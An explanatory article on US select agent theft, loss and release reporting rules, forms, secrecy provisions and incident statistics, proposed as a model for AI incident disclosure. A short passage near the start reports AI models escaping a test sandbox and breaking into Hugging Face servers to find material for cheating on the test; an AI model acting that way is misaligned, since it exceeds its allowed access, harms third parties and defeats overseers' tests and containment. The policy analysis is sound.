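# Select agent theft, loss and release reporting as a model for AI security incident disclosure

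## What are select agents, and why compare their reporting rules with AI security?

Select agents are pathogens and toxins that the United States regulates by name because they could pose a severe threat to human, animal or plant health, or to animal and plant products. Examples include *Bacillus anthracis*, the bacterium that causes anthrax, the foot-and-mouth disease virus, which threatens livestock, and the toxin ricin. A university, company or public agency that wants to possess, use or transfer any select agent must register with the Federal Select Agent Program (FSAP), submit to inspections, and immediately report every theft, loss or release to the program.

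Companies that build the most capable AI models also have security incidents. Outsiders can steal a model or access it without permission, and in 2026 some models broke out of their makers' test environments. Nobody outside the companies knows how often this happens. FSAP has collected incident reports for more than twenty years, and it publishes yearly totals while keeping the individual reports confidential. This makes it a natural place for AI regulators to look for a design they could borrow.

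### The list and the people who work with it

Two agencies run FSAP together: the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and, within the Department of Agriculture, the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS). The CDC regulates agents that cause disease in people, and APHIS regulates those that threaten animals and plants. Both regulate some agents, such as the bacterium that causes anthrax. The list currently has 63 entries, according to FSAP's *About Us* page, and the agencies review it at least every two years.

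For the part of the list that covers threats to human health, Congress told the health secretary to consider how badly an agent harms people, how contagious it is and how it spreads, whether drugs and vaccines work against it, and anything else the secretary finds relevant, including the needs of children. These criteria leave a lot to judgment. Pillai, Fruetel and colleagues (2022), in *Application of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis Techniques for Informing Select Agent Designation*, asked 13 specialists to rank 15 criteria by importance. Ten of them put the fatality rate first, but they disagreed widely over others, such as how long a pathogen survives in the air. When the team then scored pathogens on the criteria, the results agreed well with the official list, but some pathogens scored close to any cutoff one might draw.

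The cutoff determines which accidents count. West Nile virus is not a select agent, although laboratories typically handle it at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment, according to *High-Containment Laboratories* (2009), a report by GAO, which audits federal programs for Congress. FSAP therefore doesn't count an accident in which a worker pricks a finger with a needle carrying the virus. *Trimming tiers* (2025) reports that the select agent list began in 1996 with 46 agents and toxins, had grown to 79 by 2008, and shrank to 66 after a presidential order to trim it. The same reform created "Tier 1", a subset for the agents most at risk of being deliberately misused to cause mass casualties.

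An organization that holds a registration is called a registered entity. At the end of 2024 there were 230 of them, 193 with CDC as lead agency and 37 with APHIS. Across these entities, 8,902 people had approval to handle select agents after an FBI records check. Academic institutions made up 36 percent of the entities, state and local government bodies 29 percent, companies 17 percent, federal laboratories 13 percent and private nonprofits 5 percent. These figures come from the Federal Select Agent Program's 2024 annual report.

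Entities differ greatly in size, and one entity may run many laboratories. In 2024, federal bodies held 2,763 access approvals across roughly 30 entities, or about 90 each, while state and local bodies held 972 across some 67 entities, or about 15 each. An entity can be a large federal research center or a public health laboratory with a handful of approved staff, and a count of incidents per entity does not adjust for that difference.

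Laboratories outside the 230 registered entities can also come to hold a select agent unintentionally. For example, a hospital laboratory may grow a culture from a sick patient on an open bench and find that it contains *Francisella tularensis*, the cause of tularemia. The laboratory must notify FSAP, and then register, transfer the sample to an entity that may hold it, or destroy it. Unregistered laboratories like this one sent in 23 percent of the 1,391 reports of newly identified agents that CDC received in 2024. They must also report thefts, losses and releases.

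### From mail-order plague to the 2003 rules

The program grew out of two scares. In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, a former member of the white supremacist group Aryan Nations, ordered plague bacteria by mail from a microorganism repository in Maryland. No federal rule at the time required anyone to report such a transfer. Harris pleaded guilty to one count of wire fraud for lying about the reasons for his order and got 18 months' probation, according to the Washington Post's *Supremacist Pleads Guilty In Plague Case*.

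Congress responded in 1996 with a section of the Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act that ordered the health department to list dangerous agents and control their movement. The resulting rule took effect on April 15, 1997. CDC later described a large gap in the rule, which required facilities to register only if they wanted to transfer select agents. A laboratory that already had anthrax and never shipped any did not have to register.

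In October 2001 someone mailed four letters containing anthrax spores. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Bioterrorism*, they made 22 people ill and killed five, and decontaminating offices cost more than $23 million. Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act that month, which barred certain categories of people from access to select agents. In 2002 it passed the Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act, which extended regulation from the transfer of select agents to their possession and gave the Department of Agriculture a parallel program for animal and plant pathogens. The new rules took effect on February 7, 2003, and remain in force with some amendments.

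In August 2008 the FBI alleged that a scientist at the Army's infectious disease institute was the sole perpetrator of the anthrax attacks. If so, the danger came from inside the kind of laboratory that the government relied on for biodefense. By then there were many more of these laboratories, because biodefense research had expanded rapidly after the attacks. GAO found in 2009 that no single agency was in charge of the expansion or assessing its total risk. It also observed that parts of the oversight depended on entities monitoring themselves and reporting their own incidents to regulators.

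The number of registered entities has since fallen. It was 521 at the end of 2003 and 327 ten years later, according to a history by the Federal Select Agent Program (2023), and 230 in 2024. But the number of approved people rose, from 7,636 in 2003–2004 to 8,902.

### The AI side

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models, though the exact definition varies by law. The main American example is SB 53, a California statute that has applied since January 2026. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, it is meant for developers of the most powerful and expensive models, which require an extraordinary amount of computing power. The California law therefore determines whom it covers largely by the scale of what they build, whereas FSAP works from a list of named hazards.

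Model weights are the numbers adjusted during training to produce an AI model, and they are stored as files. Anyone who copies the files can run the model on other machines without the developer's safeguards and without the developer knowing. Theft of weights is the AI incident that most closely resembles the theft of a pathogen, except that copying leaves the original files in place.

Unauthorized access, in which an outsider uses a model without taking it, is less serious than theft. In April 2026, a handful of people in a private online chat group reportedly gained access to Mythos, a model that Anthropic had restricted to about 40 companies, on the day Anthropic announced it. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. A similar case under FSAP is an unapproved person gaining access to a select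 agent. FSAP refers such cases to the FBI as security matters, but access alone does not meet the definition of a theft, loss or release if nothing is taken, unaccounted for or released.

In the third kind of incident, a model gets out of its test environment without an intruder's help. Developers test new models in "sandboxes", computing environments that are supposed to have no route to the outside. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability got out of their sandbox and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI, they looked there for material that would let them cheat on the test. The nearest laboratory equivalent is a release, an escape past the primary containment barrier.

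California's law did not require OpenAI to report the July break-in, as KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* pointed out. According to the article, nobody in Sacramento or Washington could say how often frontier models had escaped at companies that chose not to disclose it.

### Rates, and what spoils them

Answering KQED's question would require a base rate, which is how often an event happens for a given amount of exposure to it. Suppose that one town had 30 bicycle accidents last year among 6,000 cyclists, and another had 10 among 500. The second town had fewer accidents, but a cyclist's yearly chance of having one was higher there, at about 1 in 50 compared with 1 in 200 in the first town. The base rate is the number of accidents (the numerator) divided by the number of cyclists (the denominator).

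Choosing the denominator takes some care, and FSAP's own register is a good illustration. Take an invented figure of 100 incidents a year and hold it steady from 2003 to 2024. Per registered entity, the rate would more than double, from 0.19 to 0.43, because there are so many fewer entities. Per approved person it would fall, from 1.3 to 1.1 for every 100 people. The same hundred incidents would support a headline about worsening safety and another about improving safety. (Person-years of actual laboratory work would be a better denominator than either, since some approved people presumably work with the agents every day and others hardly ever.)

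The numerator has a problem of its own, which is that a regulator counts reports and not events. If *N* is the amount of exposure, *r* the true rate of incidents and *p* the share of incidents that people report, then

reports = *N* × *r* × *p*

and dividing the reports by *N* yields *r* × *p*, not *r*. Someone who sees only the reports cannot separate the two. If the share reported drops from 80 percent to 40 percent, the measured rate halves, and the laboratories look twice as safe when nothing about their safety has changed. A steady *p* would at least allow comparison between years. The damage comes when *p* moves, and it may well move in response to what the regulator does with the reports.

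Defensive reporting is one way for that to happen. It means reporting only what the law clearly requires, in the least informative words, to limit legal or reputational harm. For example, a technician might jab a thumb on a contaminated needle because the disposal bin was full, in a room where the same thing nearly happened a month before. A candid report would mention the bin and the near miss. A defensive one would record a possible exposure through the skin, a medical evaluation and a course of retraining, which would be accurate but wouldn't help anyone prevent the next injury. If the near miss was a borderline case under the rules, it would not have been reported at all. Defensive reporting therefore lowers *p* for doubtful cases and omits the causes from reports of clear ones.

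### Two uses for one report

FSAP has reason to want full reports, because the 2002 legislation requires the secretaries of health and agriculture to tell Congress every year the number and nature of the notifications they receive. HHS's *Notifications of Thefts, Losses, or Releases of Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2021) is the report for 2020. The program also follows up with each entity to make sure the right authorities know about the incident and to find ways to keep it from happening again.

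But the same report can start an enforcement case. After a theft, loss or release, the Federal Select Agent Program (FSAP) may require corrective action, suspend or revoke the entity's registration, or refer the entity to investigators who can seek civil penalties. FSAP notifies the FBI of every reported theft or loss, and mentions criminal penalties as a possible outcome. Laboratory managers know this when they decide how to describe a missing vial. The worry, for both pathogens and AI, is that using reports for enforcement makes people report fewer incidents and say less about those they do report, until the number of reports is a poor measure of how many incidents occur.

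Enforcement could also encourage reporting. A manager who expects an inspector to find a gap in the inventory has good reason to report it first, and a reporting duty that nobody enforces might produce very few reports. Whether enforcement encourages or discourages reporting overall probably depends on how likely the regulator is to discover an incident on its own. FSAP carried out 196 inspections in 2024, some of them unannounced, in a system of 230 entities, so a registered laboratory that hides a loss runs a real risk of being caught. The hospital laboratory handling tularemia is not registered, so it does not face these inspections.

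## What must a laboratory report, how fast, and who can see the report?

A laboratory that discovers a theft, loss or release must report it immediately by telephone, fax or email, and again within seven calendar days on APHIS/CDC Form 3. Three nearly identical regulations impose this duty. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Notification of theft, loss, or release* (2005), section 73.19 of title 42, covers agents that threaten people. Section 121.19 of title 9 covers animal diseases, and section 331.19 of title 7 covers plant diseases. Federal law keeps individual reports from the public, but officials who can suspend a laboratory's registration or open a criminal case can see them.

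### What counts as a theft, a loss or a release

The regulations do not define "theft" or "loss", but FSAP uses working definitions in its reports to Congress. In HHS's wording, a theft is an unlawful taking and a loss is a failure to account for an agent. A release is either an occupational exposure or an escape past the primary barriers of the biocontainment area.

"Occupational exposure" covers any "reasonably anticipated" contact with skin, eyes or mucous membranes, any puncture, or any inhalation of an aerosol that may result from doing one's job. An event can qualify even if nobody falls ill or proves that the pathogen reached the worker.

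The primary barrier is usually a biosafety cabinet, an enclosed workbench with filtered air. The laboratory room around it is the secondary barrier, according to the examples on Form 3, the Federal Select Agent Program's *Report of a Release/Loss/Theft of a Select Agent or Toxin*. A spill from a flask that breaks on the laboratory floor is a release even if nothing leaves the room, but a spill inside the cabinet is a release only if somebody is exposed.

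The regulations require more reporting than Congress did. *Enhanced control of dangerous biological agents and toxins* (42 U.S.C. § 262a) tells regulators to require notice when an agent gets out of a facility's biocontainment area, under criteria set by the health secretary. The regulators also require notice when an agent escapes a biosafety cabinet or a worker is exposed inside that area. The statutory minimum would not require a laboratory to report a needlestick in a sealed room.

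The regulations also widened the group of people who must report. The notification clauses in section 262a apply to registered laboratories, but section 73.19 applies to any "individual or entity", so it covers a hospital laboratory that unexpectedly grows *Francisella tularensis* on an open bench. That laboratory reports finding the agent on Form 4, which the Federal Select Agent Program's *APHIS/CDC Form 4* describes as the route for diagnostic laboratories. It reports any staff exposure on Form 3, where "work performed on an open bench" is a standard checkbox.

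The plant pathogen rule, *Notification of theft, loss, or release* in title 7 of the Code of Federal Regulations, has no occupational exposure clause, presumably because wheat and citrus diseases don't infect people. Under this rule, only an escape past the primary barriers counts as a release.

Small amounts of a listed toxin are exempt from the regulations only if the holder isn't registered for that toxin. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ*, a registered entity must file Form 3 after spilling an amount that an unregistered laboratory would not have to report.

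### The first notice and the seven-day form

Neither section 73.19 nor FSAP's FAQ defines "immediately" in hours. For a theft or loss, the laboratory must immediately report the agent's name and strain, estimates of the quantity and of when it went missing, the building and room, and the police agencies the laboratory has told or intends to tell. For a release, it must also describe the environment into which the agent escaped, how many people may have been exposed, what the laboratory has done in response, and what hazards remain. A competent person could assemble this information, some of it only estimated, in an afternoon.

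The full Form 3 is then due within seven calendar days. The FAQ counts the seven days from "the incident" in one answer and from discovery in another. The two dates are the same for a needlestick, but if a vial disappeared months before anyone noticed, only the date of discovery makes sense. Registered entities file through FSAP's online system, where they can save a draft and add details before submitting. Unregistered entities send the form by email, fax or post.

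A laboratory must report a theft or loss to law enforcement, but not a release. Under section 73.19, whoever discovers a theft or loss must immediately notify the appropriate federal, state or local law enforcement agencies as well as CDC or APHIS. The plant regulation is looser. It requires the laboratory to list the agencies it has notified or intends to notify, but does not expressly require it to notify them.

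If the health secretary finds that a release threatens public health or safety, section 262a requires the secretary to notify state and local health authorities and, if necessary, the public.

The responsible official at a registered entity, or the laboratory supervisor at an unregistered one, signs the form and certifies that it is true to the best of their knowledge. A knowingly false statement can bring criminal fines or imprisonment. Failing to report also violates the regulations. For any violation, the U.S. Code sets a civil penalty of up to $250,000 for an individual and $500,000 for an organization, in addition to any other penalties.

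### A needlestick on Form 3

Suppose that at 10:40 on a Tuesday morning, a technician in a registered university's biosafety level 3 animal laboratory is drawing blood from a mouse infected with *F. tularensis*. The mouse jerks, and the needle goes through the technician's glove and into their thumb.

The technician washes the wound and tells the supervisor, who calls the university's responsible official, the person with authority to ensure that the university follows the regulations. The official emails CDC the same afternoon with the agent and strain, the quantity (less than a drop of blood), the time and the room. The official also reports that nothing left the building, that one person was exposed and has started antibiotics, and that there is a risk of tularemia.

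The official must complete the form by the following Tuesday. Section A lists the name and address of the university and the names of the official and the scientist in charge. Section B records the date, place, agent, strain, quantity and biosafety level, and whether the incident was a release, a loss or a theft. The official ticks "release/potential exposure" and must then rate the severity as negligible, low, moderate or high. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Report of a Release/Loss/Theft (APHIS/CDC Form 3)* gives no criteria for choosing among the four, either on the form or in its instructions, so a physician, a biosafety officer and a university lawyer might well choose differently.

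Section C is for releases. The official ticks "needle stick/sharps" as the type. The exposure alone makes the incident reportable, so if the mouse was inside the cabinet, the official can answer "no" to the question about escape past a containment barrier. The official then records what the technician was wearing and that one person, a member of the laboratory staff, was exposed. After a few days, the answer to whether an infection resulted is probably "not currently known". Under medical care, the official ticks antibiotics, a fever watch and a blood test.

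The earlier fields take only a tick, a number or a name, but in the next one the official must indicate whether the university has begun an internal investigation and, if so, describe it and any root causes. A candid official might write that, under the university's procedure, staff restrain the mouse with one hand and hold the needle in the other, and that the same thing nearly happened in May. A defensive official could instead write that the mouse moved unexpectedly, then tick "retraining on existing policy", the first item on the list of corrective actions, and the form would still be complete. No field covers near misses or earlier incidents of the same kind.

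The only other place where the official can explain what happened in their own words is an appendix for a detailed timeline. FSAP estimates that completing the whole form, including gathering the information, takes an hour on average, which is little time to find out why something went wrong.

Now suppose that the needle had only torn the outer of two gloves. Whether this is a release depends on whether skin contact was "reasonably anticipated". An official who sees an intact inner glove may conclude that it wasn't and file nothing. Another may report the tear in case the inner glove has a hole too small to see. Some laboratories seem to report when in doubt. According to HHS, in 2020 FSAP agreed with the reporting laboratories that 24 of the releases they had reported carried minimal or no risk of occupational exposure, though some of these could have been escapes past a barrier with nobody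 nearby.

In January 2024 the health department proposed to settle the matter by defining release to include any failure of or breach in protective equipment in the presence of a select agent (Federal Register, 2024). Read literally, this definition would cover every torn glove, even the outer one when a worker wears two. Reported releases would rise, perhaps by a lot, even if laboratories were as safe as before.

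### A missing vial on Form 3

A state public health laboratory, also registered, counts its vials every March. This year, the inventory lists 40 vials of *Bacillus anthracis* in a freezer box, but the box holds 39. The vial could have gone missing at any time in the twelve months since the last count.

The responsible official notifies CDC, the local police and the FBI, and gives that twelve-month window as the estimated time of the loss. On Form 3, the official ticks "loss" and goes to Section D, which lists four types: an inventory or record-keeping error, a sample lost or discarded at the entity, a sample lost in transit, and "other". The official then names the police officer and FBI agent contacted and enters the date of the last inventory. The official must also fill in Section C if someone might have been exposed or if that isn't yet known.

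Section 73.19 requires laboratories to report a theft or loss even if the material is later recovered or the police identify who took it. A laboratory must therefore report a missing vial even if a technician finds it three days later in the next box. The form has fields for the date of recovery and how long the material was missing. Without this rule, laboratories could search first and report only what they failed to find, and the totals would omit losses where the material was recovered.

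Section 73.19 requires a laboratory to report a loss on its "discovery", but doesn't say when a missing vial counts as lost. A count that doesn't match may be only a miscount. A manager who recounts the box, checks the neighbouring boxes and finds the vial within twenty minutes could reasonably say that there was never a loss to discover. That argument no longer holds after three days of searching, and the laboratory has to decide when in between to report a loss.

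Or suppose the technician finds a note showing that a colleague sterilized and discarded the vial in June and never crossed it off. Nothing dangerous was ever at large, but for nine months the laboratory could not have accounted for the vial correctly, and the form lists "inventory/recordkeeping error" as a type of loss. CDC's *Thefts, Losses, or Releases of Select Agents or Toxins*, which covers February 2003 to the end of 2006, lists 28 reports of possible losses. Ten were inventory discrepancies that investigators blamed on poor record-keeping, and twelve involved transfers in which the entire shipment did not take place. A count of reported losses therefore reflects bookkeeping problems at least as much as missing pathogens.

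The form also collects less about the causes of losses than about the causes of releases. The questions on root causes and corrective actions appear only in Section C. Unless someone may have been exposed, a report of a loss gives the cause only through a ticked box and whatever the official chooses to include in the timeline.

### Form 6, for material nobody knew was there

Laboratories also report finding select agents that aren't in their records or that they were never registered to hold, for example when clearing out a freezer. There have been at least 100 such reports since 2003 (CDC, 2024). Many of the samples belonged to researchers who had left without handing them over. Some were labeled with obsolete names for the pathogen, and others were in laboratories that had stopped using them decades before the regulations existed.

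Form 3 suits these cases badly because its type-of-incident box offers only release, loss and theft, and finding an old vial on a shelf is none of these. The Federal Select Agent Program addresses this in its instructions for the timeline appendix, which require an entity that finds an agent in an unregistered location to explain how it found the material, what it did with it, how it reconciled its inventory, and how it will prevent further discoveries.

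CDC's proposed rule of January 30, 2024 would require anyone who discovers a select agent to report it immediately on a new APHIS/CDC Form 6. "Discovery" would mean finding an agent whose existence the finder didn't know about, whether or not the finder is registered. CDC said a standard form would help it understand how these discoveries happen and assess violations. Possessing a select agent without registration is a violation that can lead to civil or criminal penalties, so an unregistered laboratory that files Form 6 is reporting its own violation.

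Work on Form 6 has moved slowly since then. CDC's final rule of December 2024, *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2024), dealt only with the list of agents and left the other proposals to "a separate regulatory action". The rule still affects the incident counts, because it and a parallel Department of Agriculture rule removed five agents from the list effective January 16, 2025, including three species of *Brucella*, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Changes to the Select Agent and Toxin List* (2024). A laboratory had to file a Form 3 for a needlestick with *Brucella melitensis* in December 2024, but no longer had to by February 2025.

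The proposed definitions had not taken effect more than a year later. In August 2026 the list of definitions for plant pathogens in the Code of Federal Regulations still had no entry for "release".

Form 6 needs its own clearance from the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that approves forms federal agencies require the public to fill in. As a step towards clearance, CDC invited comments on the form in a Federal Register notice on September 8, 2026. Learn Laws' *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Proposes Enhanced Reporting* (2026), a summary by a compliance training company, describes Form 6 as replacing Form 3 for reporting discoveries. The summary cites paragraph (c) of section 73.19 as the legal basis, but as of May 2025 that section ended at paragraph (b). Form 6 was still a proposal when the comment period closed on November 9, 2026.

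If the proposed change becomes final, Form 3 will no longer cover discoveries. Anyone comparing Form 3 counts from before and after the change will need to know how many discoveries the earlier counts included.

### Who can see a report

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request records from federal agencies. Section 262a(h) of the U.S. Code takes five kinds of select agent record out of its reach:

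- registration and transfer documents, along with information derived from them that identifies a registered laboratory, its location or its agents;
- the national database of who holds what, and similar compilations with site-specific information;
- any portion of a record that discloses a laboratory's own security measures;
- any notification of a release, theft or loss;
- the identifying portions of inspection reports, if the agency decides that disclosure would endanger public health or safety.

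Incident notifications get stronger protection than inspection reports. An agency may withhold parts of an inspection report only if they identify the laboratory or its agents and the agency has decided that disclosing them would be dangerous. A notification of a theft, loss or release is entirely exempt from disclosure, even if it describes a needlestick and contains nothing useful to a terrorist. Nobody has to show that publishing it would do harm, and the agency cannot answer a request by releasing a copy with the name blacked out.

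The ban covers the departments of health, justice, agriculture and transportation, any federal agency that receives the information from them, and federal agencies that run registered laboratories or that fund select agent work and get the information from a grantee. It doesn't cover everyone who has a copy. An entity that files on paper must keep the form in its records, according to the Federal Select Agent Program, and section 262a(h) leaves open whether a state's public records law applies to the copy at a state university. The section also doesn't allow anyone to withhold information from Congress. The agricultural half of the 2002 legislation contains a matching secrecy rule, which the program quoted on its website in the National Select Agent Registry's *Freedom Of Information Act*.

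Congress is entitled to more information than it routinely receives. The annual report on notifications goes to one committee in each chamber. The 2020 report was a few pages long and named no laboratories. It sorted losses and releases by type, separated registered from unregistered laboratories, and briefly described the only illness, a *Coxiella burnetii* infection in a worker who had handled infected animals.

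Under a December 2022 law, the yearly report must also describe what the secretary did about the incidents and any gaps in how laboratories apply safety and security practices. Within 72 hours of receiving a report of a theft, loss or release at a federal laboratory, the secretary must tell the committees which laboratory it was and what happened, and must follow up within another 14 days with the steps taken. These deadlines don't apply to incidents at universities and companies, which may reach Congress only as part of a total in the yearly report.

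The Federal Select Agent Program publishes an annual report, though section 262a doesn't require it. The report gives totals and a general assurance. In the 2024 edition, the tenth, the program described the reported incidents as few and wrote that none had posed a significant risk to public health or agriculture. Anyone who wants more detail can request the report to Congress, since the secrecy rule covers the notifications but not a summary that identifies nobody. The 2020 report to Congress became public through a FOIA request by the campaign group Judicial Watch.

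Section 262a(h) limits only disclosure under FOIA. It gives no immunity to a laboratory that reports promptly, and it doesn't stop FSAP or a prosecutor from using the report as evidence. FSAP staff see the entity's name in the first box of every Form 3. The university whose technician pricked a thumb can expect CDC to refuse a journalist's request for the form, but it should also expect the next inspector to have read it.

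## What do the published figures show?

Laboratories reported 273 releases of select agents in 2024, the most of any year in the table below, along with nine losses and no thefts. Most of the growth in releases since 2022 came from unregistered hospital and diagnostic laboratories. Registered entities have reported releases at a fairly steady rate of roughly one a year for every three entities.

### The counts since 2003

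The figures up to 2015 come from the government's yearly reports to Congress, which CDC (2017) released in response to a records request. Those for 2018 and 2020 come from later reports in the same series, CDC's *Report to Congress on the Notifications of Thefts, Losses, or Releases* (2019) and USDA and HHS's *Report to Congress* (2021). The 2019 figures are quoted in Judicial Watch's *Records Reveal Safety Lapses and Violations at U.S. Biosafety Laboratories*. Figures from 2021 onwards come from the annual reports of the Federal Select Agent Program. The program also published annual reports for 2016 and 2017, but the table omits those years. As of July 2026, the latest report listed in CDC's *Joint Federal Select Agent Program Reports* was the 2024 edition.

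| Year | Losses | Releases | Releases from registered entities | Releases from unregistered laboratories | Infected workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003–2006 | 28 | 46 | – | – | 7 |
| 2007 | 9 | 58 | – | – | 1 |
| 2008 | 13 | 103 | – | – | 1 |
| 2009 | 17 | 196 | – | – | 1 |
| 2010 | 25 | 250 | – | – | 2 |
| 2011 | 12 | 235 | 111 | 124 | 1 |
| 2012 | 9 | 238 | 110 | 128 | 0 |
| 2013 | 20 | 199 | 107 | 92 | 2 |
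| 2014 | 10 | 185 | 103 (with losses) | 92 (with losses) | 3 |
| 2015 | 12 | 233 | 90 | 111 | 0 |
| 2018 | 8 | 193 | 66 | 127 | 0 |
| 2019 | 13 | 219 | – | – | 0 |
| 2020 | 13 | 158 | 69 | 89 | 1 |
| 2021 | 8 | 177 | – | – | – |
| 2022 | 6 | 170 | 63 | 107 | 0 |
| 2023 | 8 | 215 | 87 | 128 | 1 |
| 2024 | 9 | 273 | 83 | 190 | 0 |

There were no thefts in any of these years. A dash marks a figure missing from the source, and the last column counts only infections that the agencies attributed to a release. The split for 2015 omits 32 reports that the agencies rejected. The table's totals are about 3,100 reported releases and 20 infected workers.

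Reports to CDC alone rose from 16 in 2004 to 269 in 2010, according to CIDRAP News' *Select-agent safety reports find little public health risk* (2013). CDC officials thought that outreach and new guidance in 2008 probably explained the rise. Much of the increase came from unregistered laboratories, which submitted at least 153 of the 250 release reports in 2010.

Registered entities reported 83 releases in 2024, down from 111 in 2011, while unregistered laboratories reported 190, up from 124.

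The agencies also changed their counting rules several times. In 2008 laboratories filed 154 copies of Form 3, but the agencies excluded 38 that didn't meet the definition of a loss or release and reported 116. They rejected 17 release reports in 2014 and 32 in 2015 because the spills had stayed inside containment and exposed nobody. The number of releases in 2015 could therefore be given as 201, or as 233 with the rejected reports included. By 2018 spills were back in the list of causes, and since then the program has included low-risk releases in the total and also reported their number separately.

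The change was bigger for losses. In 2010 the agencies received 25 reports of potential losses, traced 23 of them to errors in record-keeping or accounting, and told Congress that no losses were confirmed. In 2014 they received ten reports. Laboratories had mistakenly discarded the sample in six cases and miscounted in four, and this time the agencies classed all ten as losses. The headline figures therefore show losses rising from zero to ten, even though the number of reports fell by more than half.

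Under the older, stricter standard, the agencies confirmed only three losses out of 133 reports from 2003 to 2013. One was a package that a courier apparently damaged and threw away in 2007. The other two came in 2013, when a patient sample disappeared in the post and a laboratory could not account for a vial of Guanarito virus, which causes a hemorrhagic fever. The FBI found no criminal intent in any of the three. The unconfirmed losses included three reports of missing infected mice between 2003 and 2006. Investigators believed that other mice had eaten them or that staff had sterilized them with the bedding.

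### The 2024 figures in detail

The Federal Select Agent Program attributed eight of the nine losses in 2024 to record-keeping errors. Typically, staff had used up or destroyed a vial without updating the inventory. In the ninth case, the laboratory later recovered the missing material.

The program reviewed each of the 273 releases and agreed with the laboratories that 42 carried minimal or no risk of occupational exposure. The other 231 involved exposure, but nobody fell ill. In seven of these, the laboratory decided that nobody needed medical attention. In the remaining 224, laboratories provided health services to 945 people, ranging from physical examinations and symptom monitoring to blood tests and preventive antibiotics.

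Only 69 of the 945 people were at registered entities, and 876 were at unregistered laboratories. The 41 registered and 190 unregistered "entities" they came from, according to the annual report, are probably counts of releases, because they add up to 231, the number of releases with exposure. Subtracting 41 from the 83 releases from registered entities also leaves 42, the number with little or no risk. In the Federal Select Agent Program's 2023 figures, the corresponding counts of 44 and 125 also add up to that year's 169 exposures.

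If this reading is right, every release that unregistered laboratories reported in 2024 exposed someone, compared with about half of those from registered entities. The definition of a release would explain the difference. An escape from a biosafety cabinet counts even if the room was empty, but a hospital laboratory working on an open bench has no cabinet, so in practice it reports a release only when someone has been near the sample. Unregistered laboratories also reported more people exposed per release, 4.6 compared with 1.7 at registered entities, probably because several people can handle a culture before anyone knows what it is.

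### Rates for registered entities

Dividing 83 releases by the 230 entities registered at the end of 2024 gives 0.36 releases per entity per year, or about one every three years for an average entity. This average doesn't show how many entities had a release, because it would be the same if 83 entities had one each or if ten large ones had about eight each. Some entities go for years without reporting anything.

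The rate is 9.3 releases a year per 1,000 approved people. If every approved person had the same risk, a federal entity with 90 approved people would expect a release in most years, and a state laboratory with 15 would expect one every seven years. The chance of a medical check may matter more to an individual worker. At registered entities, 69 people received health services, about one in 130 of those with approval.

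The number of releases per registered entity has changed little over a decade. It was 0.33 in 2013, 0.31 in 2015 (without the 32 rejected reports), 0.27 in 2022, 0.38 in 2023 and 0.36 in 2024. The total number of these releases fell largely because there were fewer entities.

Chance could account for much of the recent change in reported releases. Registered entities reported 20 more releases in 2024 than in 2022. If releases happen independently of each other, the standard deviation of a yearly count is roughly the square root of its average, so a count that averages 80 will typically vary by about nine in either direction. Two years' counts would then differ by at least 20 about one time in ten, even if the underlying rate stayed the same.

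The Army's infectious disease institute counts every entry into its high-containment laboratories, which gives it a denominator closer to actual laboratory work. CIDRAP News reported that in 2010 the institute had 34 safety incidents in 40,631 entries to biosafety level 3 laboratories, or about one in 1,200. At biosafety level 4, the highest level, it had six in 11,011 entries, and neither total includes an illness.

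The following year the incident rate at level 4 rose nearly fivefold, from 0.054 to 0.261 percent of entries. The institute had begun recording pinholes and small tears in the outer layer of gloves, partly to find out which gloves were poor. The proposed federal definition of a release could raise the national figures in the same way.

### Infections and lost shipments, 2004 to 2010

The main published study, by Henkel, Miller and Weyant (2012) of CDC, reviewed the theft, loss and release reports that the agency received from 2004 to 2010. It found 11 laboratory-acquired infections linked to releases. *Brucella* species caused six, *Francisella tularensis* caused four and the fungus *Coccidioides* caused one. All 11 people survived, and none infected anyone else. About half of the reports came from registered entities, where most incidents occurred at biosafety level 3. In unregistered laboratories,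 most occurred at level 2.

Their count of infections agrees well with the government's reports to Congress. From 2003 to 2010, those reports record 12 infected workers: six with *Brucella*, four with *F. tularensis*, and two with eye infections from Newcastle disease virus, a bird pathogen that the Department of Agriculture regulates. The reports do not include the *Coccidioides* case.

Henkel and colleagues put the infection rate in registered facilities at 1.6 per 10,000 authorized workers a year. That matches 11 infections over seven years, with about 10,000 people approved in each year. The calculation may slightly overstate the rate because it counts all 11 infections, and at least one of the *Brucella* cases happened in a diagnostic laboratory. If that laboratory was unregistered, its staff were not among the 10,000.

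The paper calls the rate low compared with other scientific research and development workplaces, where the Department of Labor recorded between 15.9 and 22.3 occupational illnesses per 10,000 workers a year. The comparison makes the laboratories look safer than a like-for-like one would, because occupational illness is a broad category and the 1.6 figure counts only infections with a few dozen listed pathogens. A worker with approval could develop a rash from the gloves or catch an unlisted virus, and neither would count. Some people with approval may also rarely enter the laboratory, which would lower the rate further.

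The study also found one confirmed loss during shipment in 3,412 transfers, a sample of *Coccidioides immitis* that the FBI concluded had been destroyed at a commercial shipping facility. The reports to Congress for 2003 to 2010 describe five cases of material lost in transit, including this one. Of the other four, the FBI traced one to Belgium, where it had been incinerated, and three were found, one of them within five hours. Five losses in roughly 3,400 transfers would be about 1.5 per 1,000 shipments, compared with 0.3 for the confirmed loss alone.

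The count of releases depends even more on definitions. Cossins wrote in *Dude, Where's My SARS?* that laboratories had accidentally released pathogens 639 times between 2004 and 2010. For almost the same period, the agencies told Congress of 12 confirmed releases out of about 650 reports. A release generally counted as confirmed only if a person or animal became infected. Both numbers are defensible, but 639 includes possible exposures that had no consequences, while 12 excludes needlesticks that happened not to cause disease.

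### Why unregistered laboratories have no rate

Calculating a rate from the 190 releases from unregistered laboratories would require the number of samples containing a select agent that passed through those laboratories in the year, including samples that nobody recognized. No one knows that number, because a diagnostic laboratory processes hundreds or thousands of samples a year and finds out which ones were dangerous only afterwards, if at all. The 230 entities and 8,902 approved people are not usable denominators, because they don't include unregistered laboratories or their staff.

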